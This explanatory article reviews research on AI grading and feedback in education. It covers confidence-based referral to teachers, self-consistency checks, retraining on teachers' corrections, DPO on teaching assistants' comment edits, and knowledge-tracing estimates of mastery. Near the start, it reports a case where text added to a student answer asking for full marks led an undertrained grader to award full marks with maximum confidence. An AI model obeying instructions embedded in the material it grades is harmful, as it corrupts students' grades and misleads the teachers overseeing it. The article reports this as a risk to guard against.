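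The software accepts the other 151 grades and the teacher never sees them. Twenty-seven of these are wrong, three of them by two marks or more. Some of the one-mark gaps may be legitimate differences of judgement, but the three large errors probably aren't. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would catch two of the three, but the teacher would have to review 24 more answers.

A student can also cause a confident error deliberately. The group added text asking for full marks to a student's answer. A version of the grader with too little training on the course gave the answer full marks with maximum confidence, so no confidence threshold would have caught the error.

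The 16% figure also leaves out most of the teacher's work. Before the software graded the 180 test answers, it used 657 graded answers from the same exam for training and another 139 to set the temperature. Counting these and the 29 referred answers, the teacher would have graded 825 of the exam's 976 answers, or 85%. The software used about 18 graded answers for each of the exam's 45 questions. If that is enough in general, it would save the teacher most of the marking in a larger course, such as one with 300 students.

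Before deciding on a grade for each referred answer, the teacher sees the software's proposed grade, its confidence in that grade, and the most influential words highlighted. The highlighting shows how strongly each word affected the grade, but not whether it raised or lowered it.

*CHiLLER* names Pensieve, a commercial grading platform, as the system whose way of referring answers to teachers is most like its own. According to *Pensieve Grader* (2025), the platform has processed more than 300,000 student responses at over 20 institutions.

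### Grading the same answer many times

Another way to find doubtful grades is to run the grader repeatedly and check whether it gives the same score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had three small models grade each answer 20 times, using answers from 46 students on a programming course in Amsterdam. The most common score became the automated score, and the share of runs that produced it served as the measure of certainty. If that share was below 70%, the score went to a human.

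They chose thresholds on the first assignment by maximising the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of wrong scores sent to a human, *FP* the number of right scores sent unnecessarily, and *FN* the number of wrong scores that got through. The final threshold was the median of the best values for 56 different set-ups.

The best threshold depends on whether a teacher wants to catch every scoring error or only large ones. In the CHiLLER results above, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.60 (F1 = 0.59) if every mismatch with the teacher counts as an error, and at 0.45 (F1 = 0.52) if only gaps of two or more marks count.

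Korthals and colleagues simulated human review by replacing each flagged score with one from a randomly chosen member of a team of four graders, including any mistakes that grader had made. With the weakest model and a single run per answer, about 7% of students' grades on the first assignment fell within the range of grades the human graders gave. With 20 runs per answer and human review, 61% did. Across the assignments, reviewing only the flagged answers would have cut manual grading time by 40% to 90%.

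Repeated grading can't reveal errors that a model makes in every run. If a model applies a badly worded rule the same way every time, all 20 runs will give the same wrong score, so it is better to fix the rule. On one question in the same course, the old rubric deducted a point from students who did not "explicitly mention division by zero". An earlier model often penalised students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0, and it scored 45% of answers incorrectly. With a reworded rubric and the newer models, the error rate was 14%.

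Mathematics teachers in Brussels encountered this limit with a stronger model. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, had GPT-5.1 grade each handwritten answer from six short classroom tests five times. They flagged answers whose five scores varied widely, but found no stable threshold that separated real errors from harmless variation, so a human checked every score. Grading still took about 23% less time, although the confidence interval runs from 1% to 41%.

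The reported mistakes help explain the failure. One grading key gave 4 points for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them whenever a student factored anything, even if it was irrelevant to the problem. On another question, both human graders had applied a step that was missing from the key, so the model didn't have that information. In about 3% of comparisons, the gap between the model's score and a human's was larger than any gap between two humans' scores.

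These results don't really contradict those from Amsterdam. Weaker models make more errors and vary more, so disagreement between runs can reveal more errors. Korthals and colleagues also reran their test with gpt-5 and suggest that large reasoning models might make human review unnecessary. The Brussels results are a reason for caution, because a later model still made rare but large errors there.

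### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared this with five repeated gradings and with the probability the model assigned to its yes or no verdict, which is close to what the Stockholm systems use. They tested seven open models on three datasets. Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repeated grading and 0.235 for the verdict probability.

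That doesn't mean the Stockholm group picked the wrong signal, because Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used raw scores, without the temperature scaling that could easily fix the fault they found. They also measured how well each signal ranks right grades above wrong ones, which is harder to fix. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right grade has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the larger models, the verdict probability ranked grades better than the stated confidence on two of the three datasets (0.657 against 0.639 on SciEntsBank, for instance) and slightly worse on the third.

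None of these figures is impressive, and the confidence scores also bunch near the top of the scale. All five repeated gradings agreed in 89.5% of cases, but the majority verdicts were right only about 70% to 78% of the time, so many wrong grades were unanimous. If a school allowed at most 5% of accepted grades to be wrong, the best set-up would have accepted only 19.5% of all grades. CHiLLER accepted 84%, but under a much looser standard, since 18% of the grades it accepted did not match the teacher's.

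### Letting students dispute their grades

Students can find errors that a confidence score misses, because they look at their own grades even when the software's confidence is high. According to *CHiLLER*, Avalon, a system that Armfield and colleagues presented in 2025, sends the teacher the items that students dispute.

Some review by students seems worthwhile even after a teacher has checked the grades. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) estimates that 5% to 10% of grades may still be wrong after human oversight, and recommends giving students detailed feedback so that they can object. Students may also find it easier to object to software than to a teacher. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher reports that students who would never challenge a teacher's mark readily say the AI got theirs wrong. This is one teacher's impression,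 but it is plausible.

In Brussels, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues took the highest of the five scores to avoid underscoring anyone. Disputes are a poor way to correct scores under this policy, because students rarely complain about a mark that is too high.

A teacher can find confident errors most directly by grading a random sample of the accepted answers without seeing the automated score. In Brussels, teaching assistants did something similar to check whether the model's grade was influencing the graders. Neither Stockholm paper includes such a sample in its workflow. Even 50 answers would roughly show how many errors get through, and would add some of those errors to the training data.

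### How the retraining works

*CHiL(L)Grader* works through an exam in batches. After each batch it does the following:

1. It collects the teacher's grades for all the answers it referred to her, including any where she agreed with the model.
2. For each question among them, it finds the three most similar questions in its old training data and adds graded answers from those. It also balances them so that the mix of 5-, 8- and 10-point questions matches the new corrections.
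3. It trains the model on the old and new answers together.
4. It sets the temperature again.

Training all of the model's weights would be slow, so the software trains only an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers. Where the original model has a large table of weights *W*, the adapted one uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*W* stays fixed, and training changes only *B* and *A*, two narrow tables whose shared dimension *r* is 16 here. The scaling factor *α* is fixed at 32. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain 32,000. An adapter is also easy to remove, so a bad round of training is easier to undo.

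The old answers in step 2, known as *replay*, are included to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new examples wipes out what a model learned from earlier ones. In the run without replay described in the first section, QWK fell from 0.863 to 0.025.

That run used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper reports no run of that model with replay, so it isn't certain that the missing replay caused the collapse. A smaller Llama model also collapsed, from 0.854 to −0.071, despite having replay. Replay is a standard precaution and probably helps, but it isn't sufficient, and these results don't show how much difference it makes.

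More worryingly, after the collapse the Llama model without replay was still confident enough to pass 39.7% of its grades without review, although they agreed with the true grades hardly better than chance. The confidence threshold is supposed to protect students from bad grades, but it would have let about 52 of them through. A school that retrains its grader would need to test the new version on a fixed set of graded answers before using it, because the confidence scores can become unreliable along with the grades.

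In step 4, the software sets the new temperature using the answers it accepted, and calculating the ECE requires knowing whether its grades for those answers were right. The researchers had the true grades for every answer in the experiment, but in a real exam no teacher would have graded the accepted ones. The software would need a human-graded sample of them, or would have to treat its own grades as correct, which would make it look perfectly accurate.

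### Did the corrections improve the grades?

The researchers simulated the teacher in the retraining experiments by giving the software the true grade for every answer it referred. Real teachers can make mistakes, get tired or be swayed by the automated score, so their corrections would be noisier, and the results are probably a best case in that respect.

This table shows the QWK of the accepted grades before and after retraining, as well as the QWK of the retrained model's grades on the answers it referred:

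| Dataset and batch | Coverage | Accepted, before | Accepted, after | Referred, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMI, 2nd | 35.1% | 0.458 | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| SciEntsBank, 2nd | 36.1% | 0.426 | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| SciEntsBank, 3rd | 43.2% | 0.390 | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| SciEntsBank, 4th | 47.5% | 0.412 | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| EngSAF, 2nd | 92.2% | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.070 |
| EngSAF, 3rd | 93.1% | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.049 |
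| EngSAF, 4th | 90.3% | 0.584 | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| EngSAF, 4th, stricter threshold | 44.6% | 0.602 | 0.840 | 0.420 |

According to the paper's summary, the system reaches expert level, defined as a QWK of at least 0.80, on 35% to 65% of answers across the three datasets. However, its best result on SciEntsBank is 0.764, which is below that threshold. In the next batch, agreement on the accepted grades fell to 0.410 before recovering. The researchers attribute the drop to a temporary change in the kind of answers in that batch.

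On EngSAF the gains from retraining were small. The model accepted more than 90% of the answers, so it received few corrections, perhaps 18 from the first batch if the batches were equal in size. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lifted the QWK of the accepted grades in the fourth batch from 0.672 to 0.840 with no further training (last two rows). This stricter selection of which answers to grade improved QWK more than any round of corrections did on this dataset.

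The same effect probably explains most of the headline result, the rise in QWK from 0.458 to 0.882 on DAMI. The software accepted 97.7% of the 130 answers in the first batch, so the simulated teacher supplied only three grades, and the software retrained on those and the replayed answers. In the second batch it accepted 35.1% of 131 answers, and the QWK of 0.882 was measured on those 46. Three new grades seem far too few to produce such a large improvement in a model that had already trained on 3,770.

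Coverage fell from 97.7% to 35.1% after the retraining and the new temperature setting, at the same threshold of 0.4. The paper says the "before" figure covers the answers accepted before the corrections. If the old model accepted about the same share of the second batch as of the first, the comparison is between nearly all 131 answers and the 46 with the highest confidence. The paper also lists 0.882 in the same column as the 0.669 from ordinary fine-tuning, although only the 0.669 covers every answer.

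An appendix gives results for all 131 answers, which removes the effect of selection. On questions the model had seen in training, QWK went from 0.705 to 0.719, while the share of exactly right grades fell from 41.6% to 30.3% and the average error grew slightly. On new questions QWK rose from 0.365 to 0.474 and the average error shrank from 2.31 points to 2.02. There were only 42 answers to new questions, so even that gain could easily be chance. (The paper is inconsistent about whether its "before" figures here cover these 131 answers or the whole test set.)

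Another appendix shows that selection alone can produce high agreement. With the threshold at 0.5, the same model reached a QWK of 0.925 on the accepted answers in the first batch, before it had received any corrections. That is higher than the headline figure of 0.882, though it covers only about 34 answers. After retraining, the QWK at that threshold was 0.916.

Some evidence suggests that the model did learn from the corrections. The researchers plotted accuracy against coverage for each dataset, and the retrained model did better at every level of coverage. This comparison would separate learning from selection if both curves came from the same answers. But the "before" curve comes from the first batch and the "after" curve from the second, which may have contained more answers that were easy to sort. The DAMI curve is also hard to reconcile with the 0.925. A better test would be to run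 the old and new models on the same batch and compare them at the same coverage.

About 89% of the 46 accepted DAMI grades were within one point of the true grade, so roughly five were off by more than a point. Most of the referrals were justified, since the model had graded 69 of the 85 referred answers wrongly.

The SciEntsBank results are better evidence that the model learned from corrections. Agreement across all answers, accepted or not, rose from 0.305 in the first batch to 0.619 in the fourth. In that last batch, the retrained model did better on all the answers (0.619) than the earlier version did on only the ones it had accepted (0.412), which selection can't easily explain. The model had also received far more simulated teacher grades, around 276 if the batches were equal in size, on questions that weren't in its original training data. So a few hundred corrections can probably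 improve a small model's grading of new questions. A newer model might need fewer, or might start out so much better that corrections add little.

### What CHiLLER does with corrections

The later system, *CHiLLER*, doesn't settle the question, because its researchers left repeated retraining on teachers' corrections for future work. When a teacher changes a grade, the system saves the predicted grade, the new grade and any comment in a pool meant for training later adapters. Its improvement comes from the 657 answers the teacher grades at the start, which are ordinary marking rather than corrections of the software.

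Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to retraining. Adapting the grader to the exam took about 16 minutes on a single graphics card. Getting access to a model the school can retrain is a bigger obstacle. *CHiLLER* notes that OpenAI has stopped offering organisations self-service fine-tuning, which is one reason the group uses open models on the university's own machines.

Saved corrections would be harder to learn from if the work were handwritten. The system in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) reads a photograph of the student's work and grades it in one step. If a teacher raises the grade, the new grade alone doesn't show whether the system misread a symbol or misapplied the rubric, and those errors need different fixes.

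A corrected grade would not improve CHiLLER's written comments either, because corrected grades are used to train only the grader's adapters. The researchers found that the fine-tuned grader predicted grades well but often wrote unreliable or invented feedback, so they had a second, larger model write the comments, drawing on lecture slides and transcripts. To improve the comments, a system would have to learn from the teacher's edits to them.

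## Edited comments as training data: a Stanford probability course

*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, 2025) describes a system used in two offerings of a probability course at Stanford University. Software drafted comments on students' homework, teaching assistants chose or edited them, and the researchers used those choices and edits to retrain the software before the next assignment. The software had no part in grading, so the assistants' edits changed the comments students read but not their marks.

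In a blind test, people who had taught the course preferred the retrained model's comments to GPT-4o's. It is much less clear whether the comments became more useful to students or just closer to the assistants' taste.

### From an edit to a preference pair

GPT-4o first lists observations about a student's answer. The course's own model, a fine-tuned copy of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, then drafts a comment using that list, the question, a sample solution and the student's work. The assistant sees this draft next to one from GPT-4o. She can pick one, edit one or write her own.

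The software turns each of these actions into one or two *preference pairs*, each made up of two comments on the same answer, with one marked as better.

In an invented example, the homework asks for the chance of rolling at least one six in four rolls of a die. A student answers 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, which is wrong because it counts some outcomes more than once. The software suggests two comments:

- **A:** "Good start, but you can roll more than one six, so you can't just add the chances."
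- **B:** "Incorrect. Review the rules for combining events."

The assistant likes A but adds "What is the chance of rolling no six at all?" Call the edited version C. This table shows the pairs that her edit produces, and those that her other options would have produced:

| What the assistant does | Better comment | Worse comment |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A | A | B |
| Edits A into C | C | A |
| | C | B |
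| Writes her own comment, D | D | A |
| | D | B |

The only difference between C and A is the question she added. C and B differ in tone, length and content, so comparing them reveals little about what made C better.

### How the pairs change the model

The course used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a training method from 2023. Earlier methods trained a separate model to score outputs, then trained the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. DPO skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls it the most prominent method of its kind.

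For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log r_w-\log r_l)\big)$$

Here *r_w* is the probability that the model in training gives the better comment, divided by the probability that a fixed reference copy gives it. The reference copy is usually the model before training. *r_l* is the same ratio for the worse comment. Each ratio shows how much more or less likely a comment has become. The function *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model moves from the reference copy.

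At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes C three times as likely as before and A half as likely, the loss falls to 0.61 with *β* set to 0.1. The loss depends only on *r_w* divided by *r_l*, so DPO learns which of two comments is better, even if neither is good. The loss would also fall to 0.61 if C became half as likely as before and A a twelfth as likely.

The formula in the Stanford paper lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as printed would train the model to prefer the worse comments. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the researchers used standard training software. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, correctly present the same expression as something to maximise.

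After each assignment, the researchers trained a new model on an average of 1,408 pairs, which took about seven hours on three graphics cards. That model then drafted comments for the next assignment.

### What the assistants chose

The first offering had 330 students and 15 assistants, and the second had 289 students and 13 assistants. The system ran on two assignments in the first offering and three in the second. For assignment 1, the course model had trained only on past students' work and the comments that assistants had written on it. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the course model's share of the AI comments that assistants chose:

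| Assignment | Assistant's own comment | Course model | GPT-4o | Course model's share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before DPO) | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% | 43% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 52% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% | 67% |

Assignment 4 is missing because a bug hid the equations in students' explanations from both models, and because the researchers had data for only two of its problems.

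The course model did better against GPT-4o after DPO, though not steadily. Each assignment had new problems, so some of the change may not come from training. Assistants kept writing many of the comments themselves. The published figures don't separate edited drafts from comments written from scratch, so they don't show how much writing the system saved.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) suggests one reason for the low uptake. When graders had only an AI comment to start from, they slightly preferred writing their own (60 of 112 rankings). They often found the AI comments too wordy for work without major errors, which needs little or no comment.

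The assistants' own comments also strongly influenced the training, because each one produced two pairs, while each picked draft produced only one. By my count from the table's percentages, an assistant's text was the better comment in at least about two-thirds of the pairs in each of these rounds.

 The model was therefore learning mainly to write more like the assistants, and only secondarily to choose between two AI drafts.

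### The blind comparison

Ten current or former members of the course staff compared comments without knowing where they came from. Each saw 20 pairs for each of three problems. Every pair had one comment from GPT-4o and one from either the fourth-round DPO model or the starting model.

The evaluators preferred the DPO model's comment 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% (p = 0.007). In the other 3% of cases, they found neither suitable for students. They also rated the DPO model's comments as more insightful, giving them 3.13 out of 5, compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o's and 2.82 for the starting model's. Evaluators who preferred the DPO model found its comments more specific and encouraging, while those who preferred GPT-4o found its comments clearer and more concise.

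The insightfulness ratings are the best evidence that retraining helped, because the starting model had already learned from past comments and did no better than GPT-4o. But they don't show that DPO was the reason, because the later model had also trained on hundreds of new comments by assistants, and ordinary fine-tuning on those might have worked as well. GPT-4o is an old model now, and a current one might write better comments than either without any training on the course.

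### Fewer suggestions for improvement

Woodrow and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate comments against a rubric from earlier research. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Comments by | Correct | Doesn't reveal the answer | Suggests an improvement | Positive tone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model | 0.932 | 0.980 | 0.163 | 0.989 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o | 0.862 | 0.973 | 0.229 | 0.905 | 0.664 |
| Teaching staff | 0.852 | 0.982 | 0.321 | 0.934 | 0.682 |

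The DPO model was almost always positive, but it suggested improvements about half as often as the staff and less often than GPT-4o. In the dice example, it would be more likely to praise the student's start than to ask about the chance of rolling no six.

This is odd, because the staff made the most suggestions and their comments were better in most training pairs. The staff may have written their own comments mainly on weaker answers, which call for more suggestions. That would make their figure a poor comparison, but it wouldn't explain the gap between the trained model and GPT-4o if both models commented on the same answers. The model may also have learned the staff's tone more easily than their advice. Counting the suggestions in the better and worse comments of the training pairs would help explain the result.

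The rubric's designers meant it for wrong answers, but the course also had many correct ones, for which a suggestion may be unnecessary. Some evaluators in the blind study even praised the DPO model for its actionable suggestions.

GPT-4o is also a questionable judge. It rated the staff's comments as less accurate than the DPO model's, so either the staff were wrong in about one comment in seven or GPT-4o misjudged some of them. In a second set of ratings, GPT-4o's own comments were seven times as likely to be rated inaccurate as the DPO model's. But the DPO model based its comments on GPT-4o's reading of the student's work. If GPT-4o misread an answer, it could easily make the same mistake when judging the comment and approve it.

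Researchers can also use measures other than teachers' choices to decide which comment is better. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues (2025) choose pairs of tutor messages partly by predicting which message will lead the student to a correct answer. The Stanford study did not measure what students did with the comments, unlike *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial of another system.

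### Whose taste the model learns

One assistant graded each problem, and each assignment had two to four problems, so at most four of the course's 13 or 15 assistants supplied the pairs for each round. If one of these graders disliked long comments, hundreds of pairs could reflect that preference, and the retrained model would write shorter comments for everyone on the next assignment.

The same problem affects the selection rates. The course model had its best result against GPT-4o on assignment 5, right after the retraining round that had the bug and used data from only two problems, so it is hard to credit that round for the improvement. Earlier rounds may have helped, or the assistants who graded assignment 5 may have liked the model's style.

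A larger group of teachers doesn't necessarily solve this. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, analysed 1,349 AI comments that 117 teachers reviewed on Tutoria, a feedback platform used in Brazil. Teachers sent 77.8% of the comments unchanged. 57 of the teachers never edited any, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds or more of theirs.

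Tutoria drafts one comment per answer, so an unchanged comment would not produce a preference pair. A model trained on Tutoria's edits would therefore learn mostly from teachers who edit often. It would probably also learn to explain less, since edits cut the average comment from 48 words to 41 and the share of comments with detailed explanations from 60% to 48%. Shorter comments may be easier to read, but some students need the explanation.

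Woodrow and colleagues also checked for gender bias. They estimated students' gender from their first names and found no significant correlation between gender and the comments' ratings. They acknowledge that this method is unreliable and excludes non-binary students. Similar average ratings could also hide unequal treatment of similar work, so they suggest comparing comments on answers of similar content or quality.

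### Edits that rely on information the model lacks

One Tutoria teacher replaced praise for a correct answer with a warning about possible plagiarism. The teacher may have recognised the text from elsewhere, but the model had only the question, the answer and the teacher's verdict on it. Training on edits like this could teach a model to warn honest students about plagiarism.

Medical software has the same problem on a large scale. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied AI-drafted notes that clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained added information that the software's inputs did not support.

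To test the effect on training, they simulated clinicians' edits to hospital summaries and fine-tuned three models on the results, including the Llama model that the Stanford course used. The Llama model's summaries became more like the clinicians' own, but its accuracy score fell from 2.92 to 1.95 out of 5. Removing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this drop. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they found the original model's summaries better supported than those of the model trained on all the edits. The model trained without the unsupported edits did as well as the original or better in nine.

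Jeong and colleagues trained directly on the edited text rather than on preference pairs, so the effect in a course like Stanford's might be larger or smaller. They also tried to filter out edits that reflected personal taste, but their software agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits. A course could probably filter out unsupported claims more reliably than it could filter out one assistant's preferences.

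### Other ways to learn from edits

A system can also use an edit as an example to imitate. Misra and colleagues compared this with DPO, using the same Llama model and a language model to simulate the user. They measured how much the user still had to change, relative to the length of the draft. For emails, DPO lowered this ratio from 0.51 to 0.34, and imitation lowered it to 0.42. For summaries, DPO raised it from 0.95 to 1.08, while imitation lowered it to 0.54 and combining the two lowered it to 0.21.

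DPO did better than imitation on summaries when the simulated user had fixed only some of the faults in the training drafts. This makes sense because imitation trains a model to reproduce the half-corrected draft, while DPO trains it only to prefer that draft to the original. Assistants in a hurry probably leave many drafts half-corrected. Still, the summary results suggest that a course should test a DPO model before using it, or combine the two methods.

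Another option is to store the preference as text without changing the model's weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), a language model compares each draft with the user's edited version and describes the preference behind the change. For the dice comment, the description might be "End with a question that points to the next step." The software stores each description. When a similar task comes up, it adds the descriptions from the closest earlier cases to the prompt.

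In tests with a simulated user, this reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The descriptions were often inexact. For summaries, the closest match among five possible preferences was the correct one only about half the time, compared with 20% by chance. Apple's *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* reports a later method that improves on this one by 33%.

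Written preferences would suit a course with many assistants, because the software could keep a separate list for each. The lecturer could read the lists and delete bad entries, as with rubric rules.

Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on comments for students. Woodrow and colleagues have released their code and prompts, which would make a comparison easier. Piech has since co-written *The Future of Feedback* (2026), a broader paper on AI and feedback, but the group does not appear to have published results from further rounds of the Stanford system.

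## Corrections inside a tutoring system: LearnLM at Eedi and estimates of mastery

The Stanford assistants' edits changed what students read about homework they had already finished. In a tutoring system, a correction can also change what a student works on next, because the software chooses the next problem based on its record of what the student knows.

### How the software estimates mastery

Many tutoring systems keep this record with *Bayesian knowledge tracing* (BKT), a method that Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s. For each skill, the software stores the probability that the student has mastered it.

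A student who has mastered a skill can still get an answer wrong, and one who hasn't can get it right by luck. BKT calls the probability of the first a *slip* (*S*) and the probability of the second a *guess* (*G*). If *L* is the estimate before the student answers, Bayes' rule gives the estimate after a right or a wrong answer:

$$P(\text{mastered}\mid\text{right})=\frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S)+(1-L)G}$$

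$$P(\text{mastered}\mid\text{wrong})=\frac{LS}{LS+(1-L)(1-G)}$$

The student may also learn something from the problem. If *P* is the result of whichever formula applied, and *T* is the probability of learning the skill from one problem, the new estimate is

$$L_{\text{new}}=P+(1-P)\,T$$

The version in *StanBKT* (2026) adds a probability of forgetting, which the simplest versions leave out.

Ana correctly found the price of the discounted shirt by multiplying 20 by 0.75. Suppose a tutoring system starts with an estimate of 0.5 for her mastery of this skill, with a slip probability of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2 and a learning probability of 0.1. If the software scores her answer as wrong, the second formula gives 0.05/0.45 = 0.11, and the learning step raises this to 0.20. If her teacher overrides the score, the first formula gives 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, and the learning step raises it to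 0.84.

At 0.20, the software might send Ana back to a problem about what 25% means. At 0.84, it would probably give her one more sale price to work out. If it moves students on once the estimate reaches 0.95, and Ana gets everything right from here, the two paths look like this:

| | First answer scored wrong | First answer scored right |
|---|---|---|
| After problem 1 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| After problem 2 | 0.58 | 0.96 (moves on) |
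| After problem 3 | 0.87 | |
| After problem 4 | 0.97 (moves on) | |

One scoring error means Ana has to do two extra problems. The effect depends on the settings. *BEAGLE* (2026), a system that simulates students, uses a starting estimate of 0.10, a slip of 0.05, a guess of 0.20 and a learning probability of 0.25. With those settings, Ana's estimate after her first answer would be 0.26 if it were marked wrong and 0.51 if it were marked right.

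Standard BKT also accepts only answers marked right or wrong, so a system that gives partial credit needs a cut-off. If 3 points out of 4 counts as right, an override from 3 to 4 changes Ana's grade but not the estimate of her mastery, while an override from 2 to 3 changes both.

### Why a late override means starting again

Suppose Ana's teacher overrides the first score only after Ana has solved the second problem. The estimate is now 0.58, and a programmer could try to repair it in several ways:

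| What the software does | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Changes the grade only | 0.58 |
| Sets the estimate to what it should have been after problem 1 | 0.84 |
| Counts the override as one more right answer | 0.87 |
| Recalculates from problem 1 with the corrected score | 0.96 |

Only the last is right, and it is also the only one that lets Ana move on. The second method discards her answer to problem 2, and the third leaves the wrong score in the calculation. Adding back the 0.64 she lost on problem 1 would give 1.21, which is too high to be a probability. In the method that *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) describes, each estimate depends on the previous estimate and the latest answer, so changing one score affects every later estimate. The software therefore has to keep all the scored answers, not just the latest estimate.

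Errors in a student's favour are harder to recover from. If the software scores a wrong answer as right, the estimate rises to 0.84, and one lucky guess then takes it to 0.96. The student moves on, so the software collects no more answers on that skill that could lower the estimate. An estimate that is too low leads to more practice, which gives the student a chance to correct it.

Scoring errors can also affect other students through the slip and guess values. *pyBKT* (2021), a free software library for BKT, calculates these values from logs of past answers. If a scorer wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, students who have mastered a skill will seem to slip 19% of the time instead of 10%. With values fitted to those logs, an answer marked wrong would lower Ana's estimate to 0.27, not 0.20. The fitted model would therefore lower every student's estimate slightly less after an answer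 marked wrong, even when the answer really was wrong. If teachers' overrides go into the log, the next fitting will partly undo this.

### When teachers overrule the estimate

A teacher can also accept all the scores but overrule the decision based on them, by moving a student on before the software marks the material as mastered.

Ritter, Yudelson and colleagues took up mastery learning in large-scale use in *How Mastery Learning Works at Scale* (2016). Two years later, Israni, Pane and Sales (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, analysed how 4,460 students at 18 US high schools used Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. The schools belonged to the treatment group of a large randomised trial by the RAND Corporation, with a different group of students in each of two years. The software divides algebra into short sections, and a student could leave a section in four ways:

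| How the section ended | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The student mastered it | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| The problems ran out and the software moved the student on | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| The teacher moved the student | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| The student stopped partway, for example at the end of term | 1.3% | 2.4% |

Teachers rarely overruled the software, and most students who left a section without mastering it did so because the software had run out of problems. But this varied widely by place, and in Texas, teachers overruled the software to end about 14% of sections in the second year.

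Teachers don't seem to have been mostly correcting wrong estimates for individual students. Differences between schools explained 30% of the variation in the first year and 43% in the second, while differences between students explained 3% and 1%. In about 40% of cases, at least three-quarters of the class had already finished the section, so the teacher may have been helping a student catch up. Other teachers moved a whole class on the same day, or took almost everyone out of a particular section. The practice was also more common in the second half of the school year, as state tests approached.

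Students whose teacher moved them at least once scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final algebra test than similar classmates, with a margin of error of 0.06. That difference is large compared with the software's benefit in the trial's second year, which was about 0.2. But teachers did not choose these students at random, and they may have moved students who were struggling in ways the earlier test didn't measure. Israni and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor as influential as the earlier test score would widen the margin to 0.14, so the interval would only just exclude zero. The estimated effect also varied a lot between classrooms, and in some it was positive.

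Other results from the same trial make it less clear how much mastery matters. The software helped students in the second year, when they mastered fewer sections and teachers intervened more, but not in the first. Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found that students more likely to master their sections may have benefited less from the software than those less likely to. The comparison between classmates is probably better evidence about teachers' decisions, since much else changed between the two years, including the order of topics in many schools. That comparison suggests teachers should be cautious about moving a student on early, but not that the software's estimate is always the better guide.

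These decisions would also make poor training data. The log records that a teacher moved a student on, but not whether she thought the estimate was wrong or agreed with it but had run out of time. A system that treated every such move as proof of mastery would learn to move struggling students on too soon.

### Letting people edit the record

Another option is to let people change the estimate itself. An *open learner model* is a student model that its users can see, and some designs also let students or teachers edit it.

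A BKT estimate can get stuck if teachers are allowed to set it to 1. Suppose Ana's teacher is certain that Ana has mastered percentages and enters a probability of 1. After a wrong answer, the formula gives 0.1/0.1, which is still 1, so no number of later mistakes will lower the estimate. If the software caps the teacher's entry at 0.95, one wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.73, and the software can still detect that Ana needs help.

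A direct edit can also get lost if another teacher later overrides an old score and the software recalculates everything from the list of answers. The software could prevent this by storing the edit in the same list, with its date and author, and applying it again when the recalculation reaches it.

Students may overstate what they know, for example to get out of extra practice, and some will understate it. A system can respond to such a claim with a test problem and update its estimate of mastery only after the student answers. If the estimate for Ana is 0.58 and she says she can already do this, a right answer would raise it to 0.87 and a wrong one would lower it to 0.23. Some tutoring systems let the student pick a difficulty level, then select a problem from that level, without changing the estimate based on the student's choice.

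### Human tutors reviewing LearnLM's messages

Predictions about a student can also affect how an AI tutor words its messages. Eedi, a British mathematics platform, included each student's predicted quiz score in its prompt for LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. Eedi told the model to help with more advanced concepts if the predicted score was 80% or more, and to use "brief, simple language" if it was below 50%. If the prediction is too low, the student may get an explanation that is too simple.

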